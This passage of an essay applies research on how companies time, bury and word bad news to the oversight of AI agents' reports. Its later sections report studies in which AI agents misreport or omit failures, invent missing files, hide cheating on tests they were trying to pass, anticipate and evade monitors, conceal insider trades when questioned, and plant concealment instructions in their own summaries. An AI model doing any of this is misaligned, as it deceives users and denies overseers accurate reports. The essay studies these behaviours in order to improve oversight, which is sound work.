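In the same sample, when a company announced that it would report its results on a Friday, its share price fell by about 0.28% relative to the market over the three days around that notice. The results were not yet out, so investors appear to have inferred from the choice of day that the news would be bad.

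Investors were not equally sceptical of every kind of timing. Prices did not fall noticeably when a company scheduled its report for after hours or for a busy day, although companies also tended to report bad news at those times, and those were the times when fewer people were reading. Prices still drifted down between the notice and the report in all three cases, perhaps because investors slowly worked out the pattern or because they learned the bad news from other sources. This evidence suggests that readers are quickest to suspect well-known tactics, so a sender gains more from a less familiar one. An overseer who distrusts Friday reports could still overlook an agent that reports its failures whenever thirty other reports are arriving.

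Managers keep releasing bad news on Fridays, which is odd if investors are more suspicious of Friday news but no less attentive to it. deHaan and colleagues conclude that managers either are wrong about when investors pay attention or have some other motive.

Investors also learn little about managers' motives from a single change of date, because such changes are common. In any given year, 82% of companies changed the weekday of their announcement at least once. DeHaan and colleagues believe most of these changes had mundane causes, such as clashes in executives' diaries. Just over half of companies reported on a Friday at least once in the twelve years. Switching to a late hour or a busy day did not attract enough extra attention to make up for the readers lost, even for companies with a history of suspicious changes.

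Scepticism also hurts senders with nothing to hide. A company with an ordinary reason for reporting on a Friday presumably suffers the same fall in share price. If an overseer tried to punish delay by marking down every report that arrived on a Friday evening, an agent that finished sound work then would have a reason to hold its report until Monday.

### The selection problem

Companies choose when to announce their results, so those that report on Fridays may differ from the rest. Suppose the shares of steady companies move by 3% on their results, whatever the day, and those of other companies move by 6%. If steady companies make 80% of Friday announcements and 20% of announcements on other days, the average movement is 3.6% on Fridays and 5.4% on other days. The Friday reaction looks a third weaker even though investors pay the same attention every day.

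Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argue that the Friday effect comes from differences between the companies that announce on Fridays and those that don't. They examined announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues, and at first they too found weaker reactions on Fridays for all five. They then compared companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with companies that had made none, using only announcements from Monday to Thursday. The companies that sometimes announced on Fridays got weaker reactions on the other four days too, which would not be expected if Friday itself were the cause.

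The second step was to drop the companies that never reported results on Fridays. Among the rest, the reaction was no different on Fridays than on other days. According to a seminar summary from the Tinbergen Institute, the effect also disappears once the analysis allows for each company's usual reaction, and Friday-evening results get the same response as the same companies' results on other evenings.

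DellaVigna and Pollet had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated their analysis on 27,130 announcements by companies that made 10% to 90% of their announcements on Fridays. In that group the difference in first reactions shrank, as expected if the objection were right, but the difference in later price movements grew. In their full sample, trading volume was 20% lower on Fridays, but only 8% lower after they adjusted for differences between companies, so those differences accounted for more than half of the apparent drop. DellaVigna and Pollet acknowledge that no set of controls can rule out every such difference.

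Later work mostly favours the critics. Fortunato's master's thesis, *Friday evening earnings news travel slowly*, extended the data to 2014 and corrected for results published after the market had closed, when prices cannot react until the next trading day. The Friday effect then appeared only in evening announcements, and Fortunato attributes most of it to differences between companies. The exception was the weaker first reaction to bad news, which matters most to someone trying to hide a bad result.

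Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, found no sign that investors in Australia pay less attention on Fridays. Companies there must disclose important news as it arises, so managers have less of it to save for a chosen day. Chapple, Duong and Truong also interpret the American evidence as showing an exception for earnings announcements, where the weaker Friday reaction remains after the correction.

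A cleaner test would use changes in reporting date that managers did not choose, which the calendar produces for companies with fixed schedules. A company that always reports on the fourth Tuesday of the month reports as early as the 22nd or as late as the 28th, so it reports ahead of more rivals in some quarters than in others. LeCompte, in *Extra Attention to Earliest Quarterly Earnings Announcements*, summarises a 2019 study by Noh, So and Verdi that used such shifts across 19,252 quarterly reports from 2004 to 2017. Share returns over the three days around the report were 0.5% higher when the calendar had moved a company up the reporting order than when it had moved it down. This suggests that a report's place in the order affects how investors respond, but it does not show how managers use their choice of date.

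The selection problem also applies to agents. A team may schedule its riskiest database work for weekends, when few patients are booking. More accidents will then happen at weekends, and more bad news will arrive on Monday, even from an agent that reports everything immediately. Counting bad news by weekday can't distinguish this from strategic reporting. Comparing the same kind of job on different days is better. Comparing how long the agent takes to report good and bad results is better still, because the log shows when each result occurred.

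### Holding bad news back

Managers may shift an announcement by a few hours or a day, but they may also withhold bad news for longer. deHaan and colleagues cite several studies with evidence that they do, including Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009). The possible motives include checking the figures, letting insiders sell their shares first, and hoping that good news will turn up to offset the bad. An agent could have versions of the first and third motives. It might spend three days trying to recover the 34 lost bookings before mentioning them, and an outside observer couldn't tell whether it wanted to give the overseer a complete account or to avoid having to admit the loss.

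Other studies that deHaan and colleagues review found that managers hurried to release bad news. Shareholders are more likely to sue after a sharp fall in the share price, and an early warning reduces that risk. Managers' own accounts are also mixed. In one survey, 53% of executives said they treated good and bad news alike when deciding how fast to disclose it. In another, more than a third said they would change an announcement date depending on the news.

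Investors watch for late reports, as they do for reports released on Fridays. Several studies have found that share prices fall when a company misses its expected reporting date. Investors can spot a delay because they know roughly when to expect a report, and some firms sell forecasts of the dates. An overseer of AI agents can't tell that a report is late unless the team knows when each job should finish.

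Companies may also release bad news in the evening for a benign reason, to give investors the night to study it before they can trade. Doyle and Magilke (2009), in Fortunato's summary, excluded companies that always report at the same time and found that more complex businesses tended to report after hours, apparently to allow this extra time. This suggests that not every evening announcement is an attempt to hide something, but it doesn't explain why fewer people downloaded the filings of companies that reported late in the day.

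### Presidents and data breaches

American presidents can use executive orders to direct the government without a vote in Congress, and they decide when to sign them. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) uses the 1,647 orders signed between 1979 and 2016 to test whether presidents time them strategically. It measures how crowded the news was each day by the total time the evening television news gave to its top three stories, excluding any connected with the orders.

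Presidents tended to sign executive orders on the eve of busy news days when the opposing party controlled Congress. Five more minutes of coverage for the next day's top stories was associated with a 2.3 percentage point increase in the chance of a signing, from a base of about 10%. The pattern was absent when the president's own party controlled Congress, and for routine orders.

Djourelova and Durante had no direct evidence of motive like Jo Moore's email, so they compared news that presidents could plan around, such as sporting events and election campaigns, with news they could not, such as earthquakes. Signings coincided with heavy coverage of foreseeable events but not of surprises. Signings also did not increase on days with major earthquakes, mass shootings or terrorist attacks, which crowded the news just as much. If presidents had merely happened to sign when the news was busy,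 signings should have risen on those days too.

Presidents seem to have timed executive orders around the next day's news because coverage then is more likely to include criticism from Congress. Five extra minutes of other news cut the airtime for executive orders by about 75%. Under a hostile Congress, coverage of an order was associated with a 0.7 percentage point rise in disapproval of the president, though this is only a correlation. Few orders needed hiding, since only about 1.4% made the evening news on the day of signing or the day after.

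Companies also appear to time data breach announcements for busy news days. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied American breaches from 2008 to 2018 and measured how busy the news was in each day's *Wall Street Journal*. Companies announced 4.4% more breaches on days when predictable news was one standard deviation heavier than average. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches and those with internal causes, which reflect worst on management.

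The median loss in a company's market value was $347 million when it announced a breach on a day of average news, and $85 million when the news was one standard deviation heavier. Companies choose the day here too, so the $262 million difference may partly reflect differences between the breaches, but the two results together make carelessness an unlikely explanation. The increase in announcements is small, so most breaches probably come out when they would have anyway.

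### When a delay is enough

Companies mostly gain delay from timing bad news, since share prices eventually reflect a bad result even if it is released on a Friday evening. The delay is still valuable to someone who can act in the meantime, such as an insider who sells before the price falls and keeps the money. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found that companies release their worst earnings news on Friday evenings, and that insiders then trade in the direction of the news before the price has fully adjusted.

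Whether an agent gains from delay likewise depends on what happens before the overseer reads the item. If the agent deletes a test file on Friday and anyone can restore it on Monday, late reading does almost no harm. With the lost bookings, however, even a full and accurate report can't undo a patient's journey to a clinic that isn't expecting them. The same is true of payments, emails to customers and software releases, and of the overseer's own decision if they approve a week's work on Friday and rarely reopen it. To judge how much a reporting delay matters, an overseer should compare it with the time left to prevent the harm, which may be an hour for one job and a month for another.

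Agents differ from companies in several ways that make bad news easier for an agent to hide. A public company has thousands of readers who compete with one another. An analyst who studies a neglected report can profit by trading on it, and the trade moves the price, which alerts people who never opened the report. A typical agent has one overseer, who gains nothing by being first, and no other reader makes up for it if that person skips the report.

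American companies must also, by law, publish their results by a deadline, whether the results are good or bad, and managers who delay disclosing bad news risk a lawsuit. The studies of earnings announcements therefore concern when and how visibly a company reports a figure it must eventually report. An agent has no such obligation unless its overseer imposes one, and an item it delays may never be reported.

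Investors' inattention is also easier to detect than an overseer's. In DellaVigna and Pollet's data, late price movements over the 75 days after an earnings announcement show that investors missed something and roughly how much. There is no such measure when an overseer misses a line about lost bookings. The first sign may be an angry patient, or there may be no sign if nobody outside the team would notice the failure.

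In other respects the overseer is better placed than an investor. The overseer has the log and software that can send each report immediately. Unlike an economist studying a president, the overseer can also run the same job many times with different reading habits and see whether the agent's timing changes.

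## How companies make bad news hard to notice inside a report

When a company must publish a bad result on a fixed date, its managers still choose the report's headline, the order of the items, the wording, and the earlier figure they compare the result with. American rules require them to give official and adjusted profit figures equal prominence, but otherwise leave the format of an earnings press release largely to them.

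### Numbers in the headline

Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2018), in *Headline Salience, Managerial Opportunism, and Over- and Underreactions to Earnings*, counted the numbers, other than dates, in 17,332 headlines of annual earnings press releases from 1998 to 2008. AMAG Pharmaceuticals announced only that it was reporting its results, so its headline scored zero. Coach, the handbag maker, reported a profit of $0.18 per share, up 80%, and a 30% gain in sales, so its headline scored three, the highest possible score. About 72% of headlines contained no numbers.

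They then compared share prices after good and bad surprises. In the three days around an announcement, shares in the tenth of companies with the best surprises beat shares in the worst tenth by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Each extra number in the headline widened that gap by about 1.4 points. Over the next 60 trading days, each extra number was associated with a 2.2-point movement in the opposite direction, which suggests investors had overreacted at first.

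Both effects came from companies that had beaten analysts' forecasts. For the other companies, numbers in the headline made no clear difference to the price. The study is therefore better evidence that managers can draw attention to good news than that they can make bad news hard to notice.

Some managers seem to have tried to make bad news less noticeable by choosing a flattering comparison. Dataram announced a 60% increase in earnings and 43% growth in sales in its headline, although its earnings had fallen short of the forecast. A company that earned 10 cents a share last year and 16 cents this year can truthfully announce a 60% rise, even if analysts expected 18 cents. Such headlines apparently did not fool investors, perhaps because investors could compare the earnings with the forecasts themselves. An AI agent's overseer can make a similar comparison only if somebody wrote down beforehand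 what the job should achieve. Otherwise, if the overnight agent reported "34 bookings lost, down from 60 last month", the overseer might mistake an accident for an improvement.

The best evidence of motive is that headlines tended to vary with managers' own financial interests. Insiders tended to sell more shares in the month after a headline full of numbers, but they might have been taking advantage of a price that the headline had already raised. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at shares and options that chief executives had recently become free to sell, usually on dates set years earlier. The more a chief executive stood to gain from a higher price on those holdings, the more numbers the headline tended to contain. Headlines tended to contain fewer numbers before an award of stock options, when managers usually prefer a low price, so a fixed house style would not explain both patterns.

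However, Huang and colleagues found no link between the numbers in a headline and a release on a Friday or busy day, when investors are more likely to be distracted. They suggest that adding numbers has so little downside that managers have no reason to save them for such days.

Huang and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Files, Swanson and Tse of restatements, which are companies' corrections to their earlier accounts. Share prices reacted most when the correction was in the headline of the press release, less when it was in the body, and least when it was in a footnote at the end. Some of that difference may arise because companies are more likely to put minor corrections in footnotes.

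Companies may often put good news first just out of habit. *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?* (2018) also found that companies concentrate positive information in the first section of the release, but that managers' incentives do not appear to drive this. An overseer should expect even an agent with nothing to hide to put its successes at the top of its report.

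### Changes that nobody points out

In its annual report filed in early 2009, the medical products company Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids. The next report, filed in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the pump almost three times as often, but the share price hardly moved. In late April, the *New York Times* reported that the American regulator was tightening its rules on such pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

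Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, use this case to introduce a study of American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. They compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. The simplest to calculate by hand is Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

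"We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of the six different words they contain between them, so their similarity is 0.83. The first sentence and "We expect weakness in sales" share two of eight, so their similarity is 0.25. The other measures account for how often each word appears, count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, or add up the words that a standard document-comparison tool marks as changed.

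Cohen and colleagues then calculated the profit from buying shares in the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and betting against the fifth whose reports had changed most. With larger companies given more weight, and after adjusting for common risks, this would have earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month, depending on the measure. The return reached 1.88% a month when they looked only at changes in the section on risk factors, although they regard their results for individual sections as suggestive. The gains built up for as long as 18 months and did not reverse, so the changes evidently contained real news about the companies. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone.

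On average, prices did not react when the reports came out. Investors react at least partly at once to earnings news released on a Friday, but here they seem to have missed the information altogether until later events revealed it. The average annual report runs to about 44,500 words. Its tables usually show last year's figures beside this year's, but a reader who wants to compare the text has to find the old report.

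Two more results support this explanation. The regulator's download records show which readers downloaded both the current report and the previous one. When more readers had downloaded both, prices reacted sooner and the later movement was weaker, though the weakening was statistically clear for only two of the four measures. The later movement also came mainly from the two-thirds of reports that did not use phrases such as "compared to last year". When a company made the comparison itself, investors were less likely to miss the change.

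None of this shows that companies meant to hide anything. Cohen and colleagues point out that shareholders often sue companies for leaving out bad news, which gives company lawyers a reason to add warnings. These warnings can protect a company in court even if nobody notices them.

The same thing could easily happen in an agent's routine reports. Suppose the overnight agent ends every report with the same paragraph about backups, and one night changes "all clinics" to "most clinics". An overseer who has read the paragraph fifty times will probably skip it. Jaccard similarity would not help much. If the report contains 100 different words and the agent replaces one with a new word, the two versions share 99 words out of 101, a similarity of 0.98. Because the score doesn't measure how much a change matters, an overseer would need to see the altered words.

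### Hard reading and hard explaining

Bad news can also sit in a report's main text, in sentences that few people finish. Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, measured this with the length of the report and the Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text at first reading:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

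Complex words are roughly those with three or more syllables. A text with 12 words per sentence and 10% complex words scores 8.8, and one with 25 words per sentence and 20% complex words scores 18.

Companies with lower earnings wrote longer reports that were harder to read, as measured by their Fog scores. According to the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, Li used more than 55,000 annual observations of companies and found that reports also became harder to read when earnings fell from one year to the next. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had longer-lasting profits.

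Reports of bad results may be more complex simply because bad results take more explaining. The overnight agent can describe a successful clean-up in one line, but to describe the accident properly, it has to say what the script matched by mistake, what the backup contained and why 34 bookings were not in it. A one-off profit also needs more explanation than a steady one, so the finding about lasting profits does not rule this out. *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (Bertomeu, 2023) argues that researchers should treat complexity as partly a product of a company's transactions, not only of how it reports them.

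Aghamolla and Smith (2023), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, allow for both explanations. In their model, telling investors more requires a more complex report, but a manager can also add irrelevant details or needless technical language that tell them nothing. Only sophisticated investors understand the complex version. The two kinds of complexity could have the same Fog score. In real reports, Aghamolla and Smith found that complexity does not simply rise as performance gets worse, although it would be expected to if managers used complexity only for concealment.

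Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017), in *Earnings management and annual report readability*, found a case that fits concealment better. Companies that had probably adjusted their accounts or operations to beat the previous year's earnings had more complex management commentary, although Li's general pattern would predict easier reading when earnings are higher. Their reported results were good, so the writers had no failure to explain, though they may have had some unusual transactions to describe.

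Long texts can put readers off, whatever the reason for their length. A University of Chicago thesis by Umar used randomised headlines from Seeking Alpha, an investment website, and found that increasing length by one standard deviation reduced views by 12%. More negative headlines got slightly more views, so a short, plain statement of bad news should attract readers. Umar also studied earnings releases, whose titles are longer when the company's name is longer, whatever the news. Longer titles led to less trading and an initial underreaction of 0.4 percentage points, which disappeared within a month. Huang and colleagues had found that headline length had no effect on prices, but they compared headlines whose length the companies had chosen. Umar's method better separates the effect of length from the effect of the news.

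### An experiment with truthful senders

A laboratory experiment can rule out the possibility that a report is complex only because its subject is difficult, since the experimenter decides what the sender knows and makes a simple report available. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report their private information truthfully but let them choose how complex to make the report. In the booking example, the choice would be between a simple "34 lost" and a more complex "restored 180 of 214".

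Senders chose complex reports more than half the time. This helped them because receivers made systematic mistakes in judging those reports. Every sender could have told the truth in a simple report, so the difficulty of conveying the facts cannot explain the choice, although it might in Li's data. The experiment shows that people will use complexity to hide unwelcome facts when they gain by it, but it does not show how often companies do so.

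It is less certain why receivers made mistakes. In the 2018 version of *Complex Disclosure*, Jin and colleagues reported that complexity still worked to hide bad news even though receivers understood why senders used it. The 2022 version leaves open whether receivers were naive about the senders' motives or overconfident about their own ability to work out the answer. Training that warns overseers about complex reports could help the naive ones, but overconfident overseers already believe they can see through such reports. Requiring the agent to state the number lost would help both.

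### Combining wording with timing

A company could combine difficult wording with an unexpected filing date. *The Strategic Gap* (Neupane, 2026) tested whether this combination slows investors down, using 484,796 American regulatory filings. Its complexity score draws on how densely a filing uses words from a financial dictionary. To measure timing, the study trained a forecasting model on each company's past filing delays to predict the next one, and treated companies as less predictable when the model's predictions varied more widely. About 23% of filings combined above-average complexity with below-average predictability.

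Neupane concludes that this combination slows the market's discovery of the truth by 60%. That figure comes from a measure called discovery velocity:

discovery velocity = share-price movement over days 1 to 10 after filing / movement predicted from the negativity of the text

Despite its name, velocity here is a ratio of two price movements. If the text implied a fall of 0.1% and the shares fell by 0.3%, the velocity would be 3, whether the fall took one day or ten. The window opens the day after filing, so a price that adjusted fully on the filing day would get a low score. DellaVigna and Pollet treated late price movement as a sign that investors had missed the news. By that reasoning, less movement in the following days could mean that investors had read the news promptly.

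The detailed results also don't fit the conclusion well. Average velocity was 3.07 for simple, predictable filings and 1.23 for complex, unpredictable ones, the source of the 60% figure. But it was 3.83 for filings that were only complex and 3.65 for those that were only unpredictable. If each tactic obscured bad news, both figures should have been below 3.07. A regression testing whether the two tactics reinforce each other showed no sign that they do (p = 0.938, meaning chance alone would produce an effect at least as large about 94% of the time). Neupane also had usable share returns for only 271,795 of the filings, or 56%.

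The study did not measure intent directly. A company with messy accounts might well file at odd times and write dense text because its staff are struggling. In 87% of the 39 extreme cases Neupane picked out, insiders sold shares within a five-day window around the filing, but this is evidence of intent only if such sales were much rarer around ordinary filings. The timing measure is still a useful idea because it compares each company with its own history instead of with a fixed deadline.

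### Applying the measures to an agent

An overseer can calculate most of these text measures for an agent's reports and use the log to compare reports on jobs of similar complexity. This partly answers the objection to Li's study. The table lists five devices, the measure researchers used to detect each one in companies' reports, and an equivalent for the overnight agent.

| Device | Measure used on companies | Equivalent for the overnight agent |
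|---|---|---|
| Position | Files, Swanson and Tse compared price reactions to corrections in headlines, body text and footnotes | Count the lines before the first mention of a loss |
| Length | Umar compared views of longer and shorter headlines | Count the words in reports on good and bad jobs with similar numbers of steps |
| Wording | Li calculated the Fog index | Calculate it separately for passages about successes and failures |
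| Choice of comparison | Huang and colleagues checked upbeat headlines against analysts' forecasts | Check the agent's chosen comparison against the target set before the job |
| Unmarked change from the last report | Cohen and colleagues measured the similarity of successive reports | List every altered word in a recurring report that the agent did not point out |

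## What AI agents' reports leave out

Most studies of AI agents' reports examine whether a report mentions what happened and describes it accurately. A few come closer to testing whether agents play down bad news on purpose.

### How much of the log reaches the report

The most detailed measurements come from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who used a public collection of sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 83% of them. Besides the log and the closing report, most agents leave some statement of what they plan to do. To compare these records, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported claims into six types, such as reading a file, editing a file and running a command. They then matched each claim in the report to at most one action in the log and calculated

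omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

Omission averaged 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, which is the basis for their finding that reports mention 9.4% of actions.

Much of this omission follows from the length of the sessions. Each claim can match at most one action, so in a session with the median 59 actions and four claims, the omission rate is at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however well the agent chooses what to mention. The sentence "I removed the duplicate bookings" would count as one action even if the agent had run a dozen commands to do it. But the AI model that did part of the matching counted too many actions as mentioned, so the true share may be below 9.4%.

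Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could work out from the report alone. They gave each report to a language model, asked it to list the types of action that the report implied, and compared the list with the log:

F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions in the list + actions in the log)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The average over 5,289 sessions was 0.20, which the paper describes as about a fifth of the log. This score, F1, also falls when a report is short. If the model lists four actions and all four match a log of 59 actions, F1 is 8/63, or 0.13, even though the reader has drawn no false conclusion. Because the score counts only types of action, a reader who correctly infers three edits may still not know which files the agent changed.

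Neither measure helps an overseer much in telling whether a job has gone wrong. Agents omitted about as much in sessions that later needed correction as in other sessions, and F1 was unrelated to how far the agent had departed from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that incomplete reports are normal and do not indicate a problem.

The claims in the reports were often hard to check. About 63% of the 20,641 claims described an action, but 32% described an outcome, which a list of actions cannot directly confirm. Some claims were false or at least unsupported. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although every command it ran had only searched the text of the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such step. Only 5% of claims concerned something the agent had not done,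 which would include admissions such as "I did not run the tests".

### Reports that follow an abandoned plan

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the report then described the plan or the work, so they calculated a "repair index":

repair index = share of the report's steps found in the plan − share found in the log

Steps count only if they appear in the same order. Suppose the overnight agent plans to read a script, edit it and run the tests. It actually reads the script, edits it, reads and edits it again, and never runs the tests. If its report mentions an edit and then a test run, both steps appear in the plan but only the edit appears in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

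Over the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as the work departed from the plan. In a regression, the expected index, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.77 higher for a log that contained none of the planned steps than for one that contained all of them in order.

Part of this rise follows from how the index is calculated. When the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log, so the index can't be above zero. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. Some upward trend could therefore appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's estimate barely changed when they adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but that adjustment doesn't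 remove the constraint.

This need not be deliberate. An agent may use its plan as an outline for its summary, or training may have taught it to tell a tidy story. An overseer who had approved the plan could still miss a skipped step, because a report that matches the plan gives no reason to look for one.

### Planted faults

Sessions from real projects don't show how often an agent had a failure to report, so some researchers build failures into test tasks. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks, each containing an obstacle. Another AI model judged whether the agent's answer disclosed the obstacle.

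| Obstacle | Average share of cases in which the agent did not disclose it | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 63% | 28% and 98% |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76% | 55% and 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is beside it | 54% (used the other file without telling the user) | 3% and 90% |
| The agent has no tool to download the file | 72% | 30% and 98% |
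| The file does not exist online | 61% | 0% and 83% |

An agent that can't open a medical file but answers a question about it without mentioning the problem has left out bad news. It has also come close to making a false statement, because the user will assume that the answer came from the file. In the two download tasks, some agents went further and invented the missing document, in 22% of cases when the download tool was missing and 45% when the file did not exist.

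The judge counted an agent as honest if either its answer or the invented file contained any hint that the file's contents were made up. GPT-5 often invented files but consistently labelled them as synthetic, so it scored well. A user who read only the answer could miss a label inside the file, so some of the reporting that Guo and colleagues count as honest may not have been prominent.

Agents seem to leave out many problems, though not all, because the answer format has no room for them or because the agents weren't clearly told to report them. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list, and an agent that may reply only "B" cannot mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had disclosed least, the share of undisclosed failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. In a separate test, they told the same models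 not to guess and to report any problem, and the share fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) studies a case closer to the lost bookings and has a more reassuring result. Agents damaged a database in 739 trials and wrote a report in 616 of them. An automatic scorer flagged 49 of those reports for missing or denying the change. A reading of all 49 showed that 23 were accurate, such as one that named the table the agent had deleted and then correctly stated that another was untouched. So at least 26 of the 616 reports (4.2%) missed or denied the damage.

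The remaining 123 trials ended without any report, nearly always because the agent ran out of turns. Even an overseer who read every report would have learned nothing about the damage in those trials. The missing reports don't imply that the agents meant to hide it, and overseers can find these cases by checking which jobs have produced no report.

The two experiments differ too much to compare their rates directly. Guo and colleagues' agents had to admit that they could not do what the user wanted, whereas the database agents only had to describe a change they had made. The scoring in the database experiment was also lenient. A report passed if it contained the name of something the agent had changed, even if the name appeared only on the last line or the report did not clearly state the loss.

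### What developers notice

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 for exchanges in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported its own progress. Typically, the agent said that an upload or a test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had not.

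The 22.6% figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many reports were false. The share was 27% in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and 20% in sessions inside a code editor. It grew over the period, but the growth was not statistically significant within either setting. Part of the overall rise may reflect the larger number of command-line sessions in later months.

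In 28% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken a rule that the developer had set and reported that it had followed it. These cases matter more to an overseer than general overstatements of success, because the developer may make a decision that depends on the rule having been followed.

Developers can object only to what they notice, so if an agent admits a failure in the ninth item of a list and the developer never reads that far, the session contains no complaint for Tang and colleagues to count. Their method therefore catches false statements that soon come to light but misses almost all the bad news that is successfully buried. They also drew 5,785 of their sessions from a public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the samples overlap and the two studies are not fully independent.

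### Cheating described in the reasoning but not in the report

None of these results shows whether an agent recognised the missing fact as bad news. Some models write out their reasoning before they act or reply, and researchers who can read that reasoning can compare it with the model's reports to the user. The clearest evidence of this kind concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in a family that OpenAI released in mid-2026.

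Sol had a lot of cheating to disclose. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means improving a test score by exploiting a bug or using a method that the task forbids.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to see how it would behave when it had an incentive to cheat. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its solution for the user, although it called the same methods cheating in its reasoning.

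The overnight agent might leave the 34 bookings out of its report because it never noticed the loss. That explanation is much less likely for Sol, which had already described its own conduct in terms that a user would find alarming. Saving space doesn't justify the omission either, because a user who sees an impossibly good score needs to know how the agent got it.

It is less clear that Sol chose its wording based on what the user would notice. OpenAI also says that Sol showed signs of anticipating how others might monitor it, and in some cases took more sophisticated steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to avoid the checks it expected. This is consistent with strategic reporting, but a model that had learned to write cheerful summaries of every job would also leave out the cheating, regardless of who was reading.

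In OpenAI's own tests with broken tools and impossible coding tasks, Sol sometimes misled the user even though its reasoning had treated the fault as temporary or included a plan to be open about it. Its final message could present unverified work as complete. An agent can therefore write a misleading report without stating any intention to mislead, and an overseer who read only the reasoning would have expected an honest report.

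The system card gives no rate for the played-down cheating beyond "often", and tasks with impossible targets are unusual. Its other results suggest that concealment is much rarer in most work. UK AISI gave Sol partly completed transcripts in which an agent had begun to sabotage AI safety research. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of them. In 76% of those cases, or less than 1% of all the transcripts, Sol discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it in its messages to the user. When Sol started a task afresh, UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage.

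OpenAI also estimated how Sol would behave in ordinary use by having it answer samples of past ChatGPT conversations. In this test, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Serious cases still occurred in OpenAI's internal use. In one, Sol updated a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When a user challenged it, Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer.

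### Asking the agent afterwards

Direct questions worked well in Xu and colleagues' study, but those were mostly questions of fact that the agent had no obvious reason to dodge. Agents give worse answers to questions about misconduct. UK AISI reports that, in its tests, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked about it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as allowed. UK AISI notes that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

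*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated investment firm where the rules were hard to mistake. An agent received a tip about a coming merger and had to decide whether to trade, then report its reasons to a manager and answer a direct question about what it had known. Nobody told it to use or hide the tip. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of all runs, and in 31.0% of all runs they both concealed the reason and kept up the deception when questioned. For teams of three agents, the figures were 68.2% and 62.2%.

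Single agents that made the improper trade deceived the manager throughout in 88% of cases, and teams that made it did so in 91%. Working in a team made the trade more likely but hardly changed how often agents hid it afterward.

These rates are a poor guide to current agents because Onyame and colleagues used open models from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the instructions urged the agent to put profit above almost everything else. The experiment still shows that asking an agent directly can be useless when an honest answer would reveal misconduct.

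### Instructions to hide mistakes

An agent can also prepare to hide a mistake before it writes its report. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long job periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) cites two incident reports about these summaries that OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI's models had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes.

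An agent writes such a summary for itself, but the summary could still affect its report to the overseer. If the overnight agent summarized its work just after deleting the bookings and added an instruction not to mention the deletion, it might follow that instruction when it wrote its report half an hour later. The overseer would see only the omission. To find the cause, someone would have to read the summary, which an ordinary log of commands and file edits may not include.

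The incidents are important because no researcher asked the models to behave badly. They do not show how often such behavior occurs, or whether the instructions led to misleading reports.

### A journal that nobody opens

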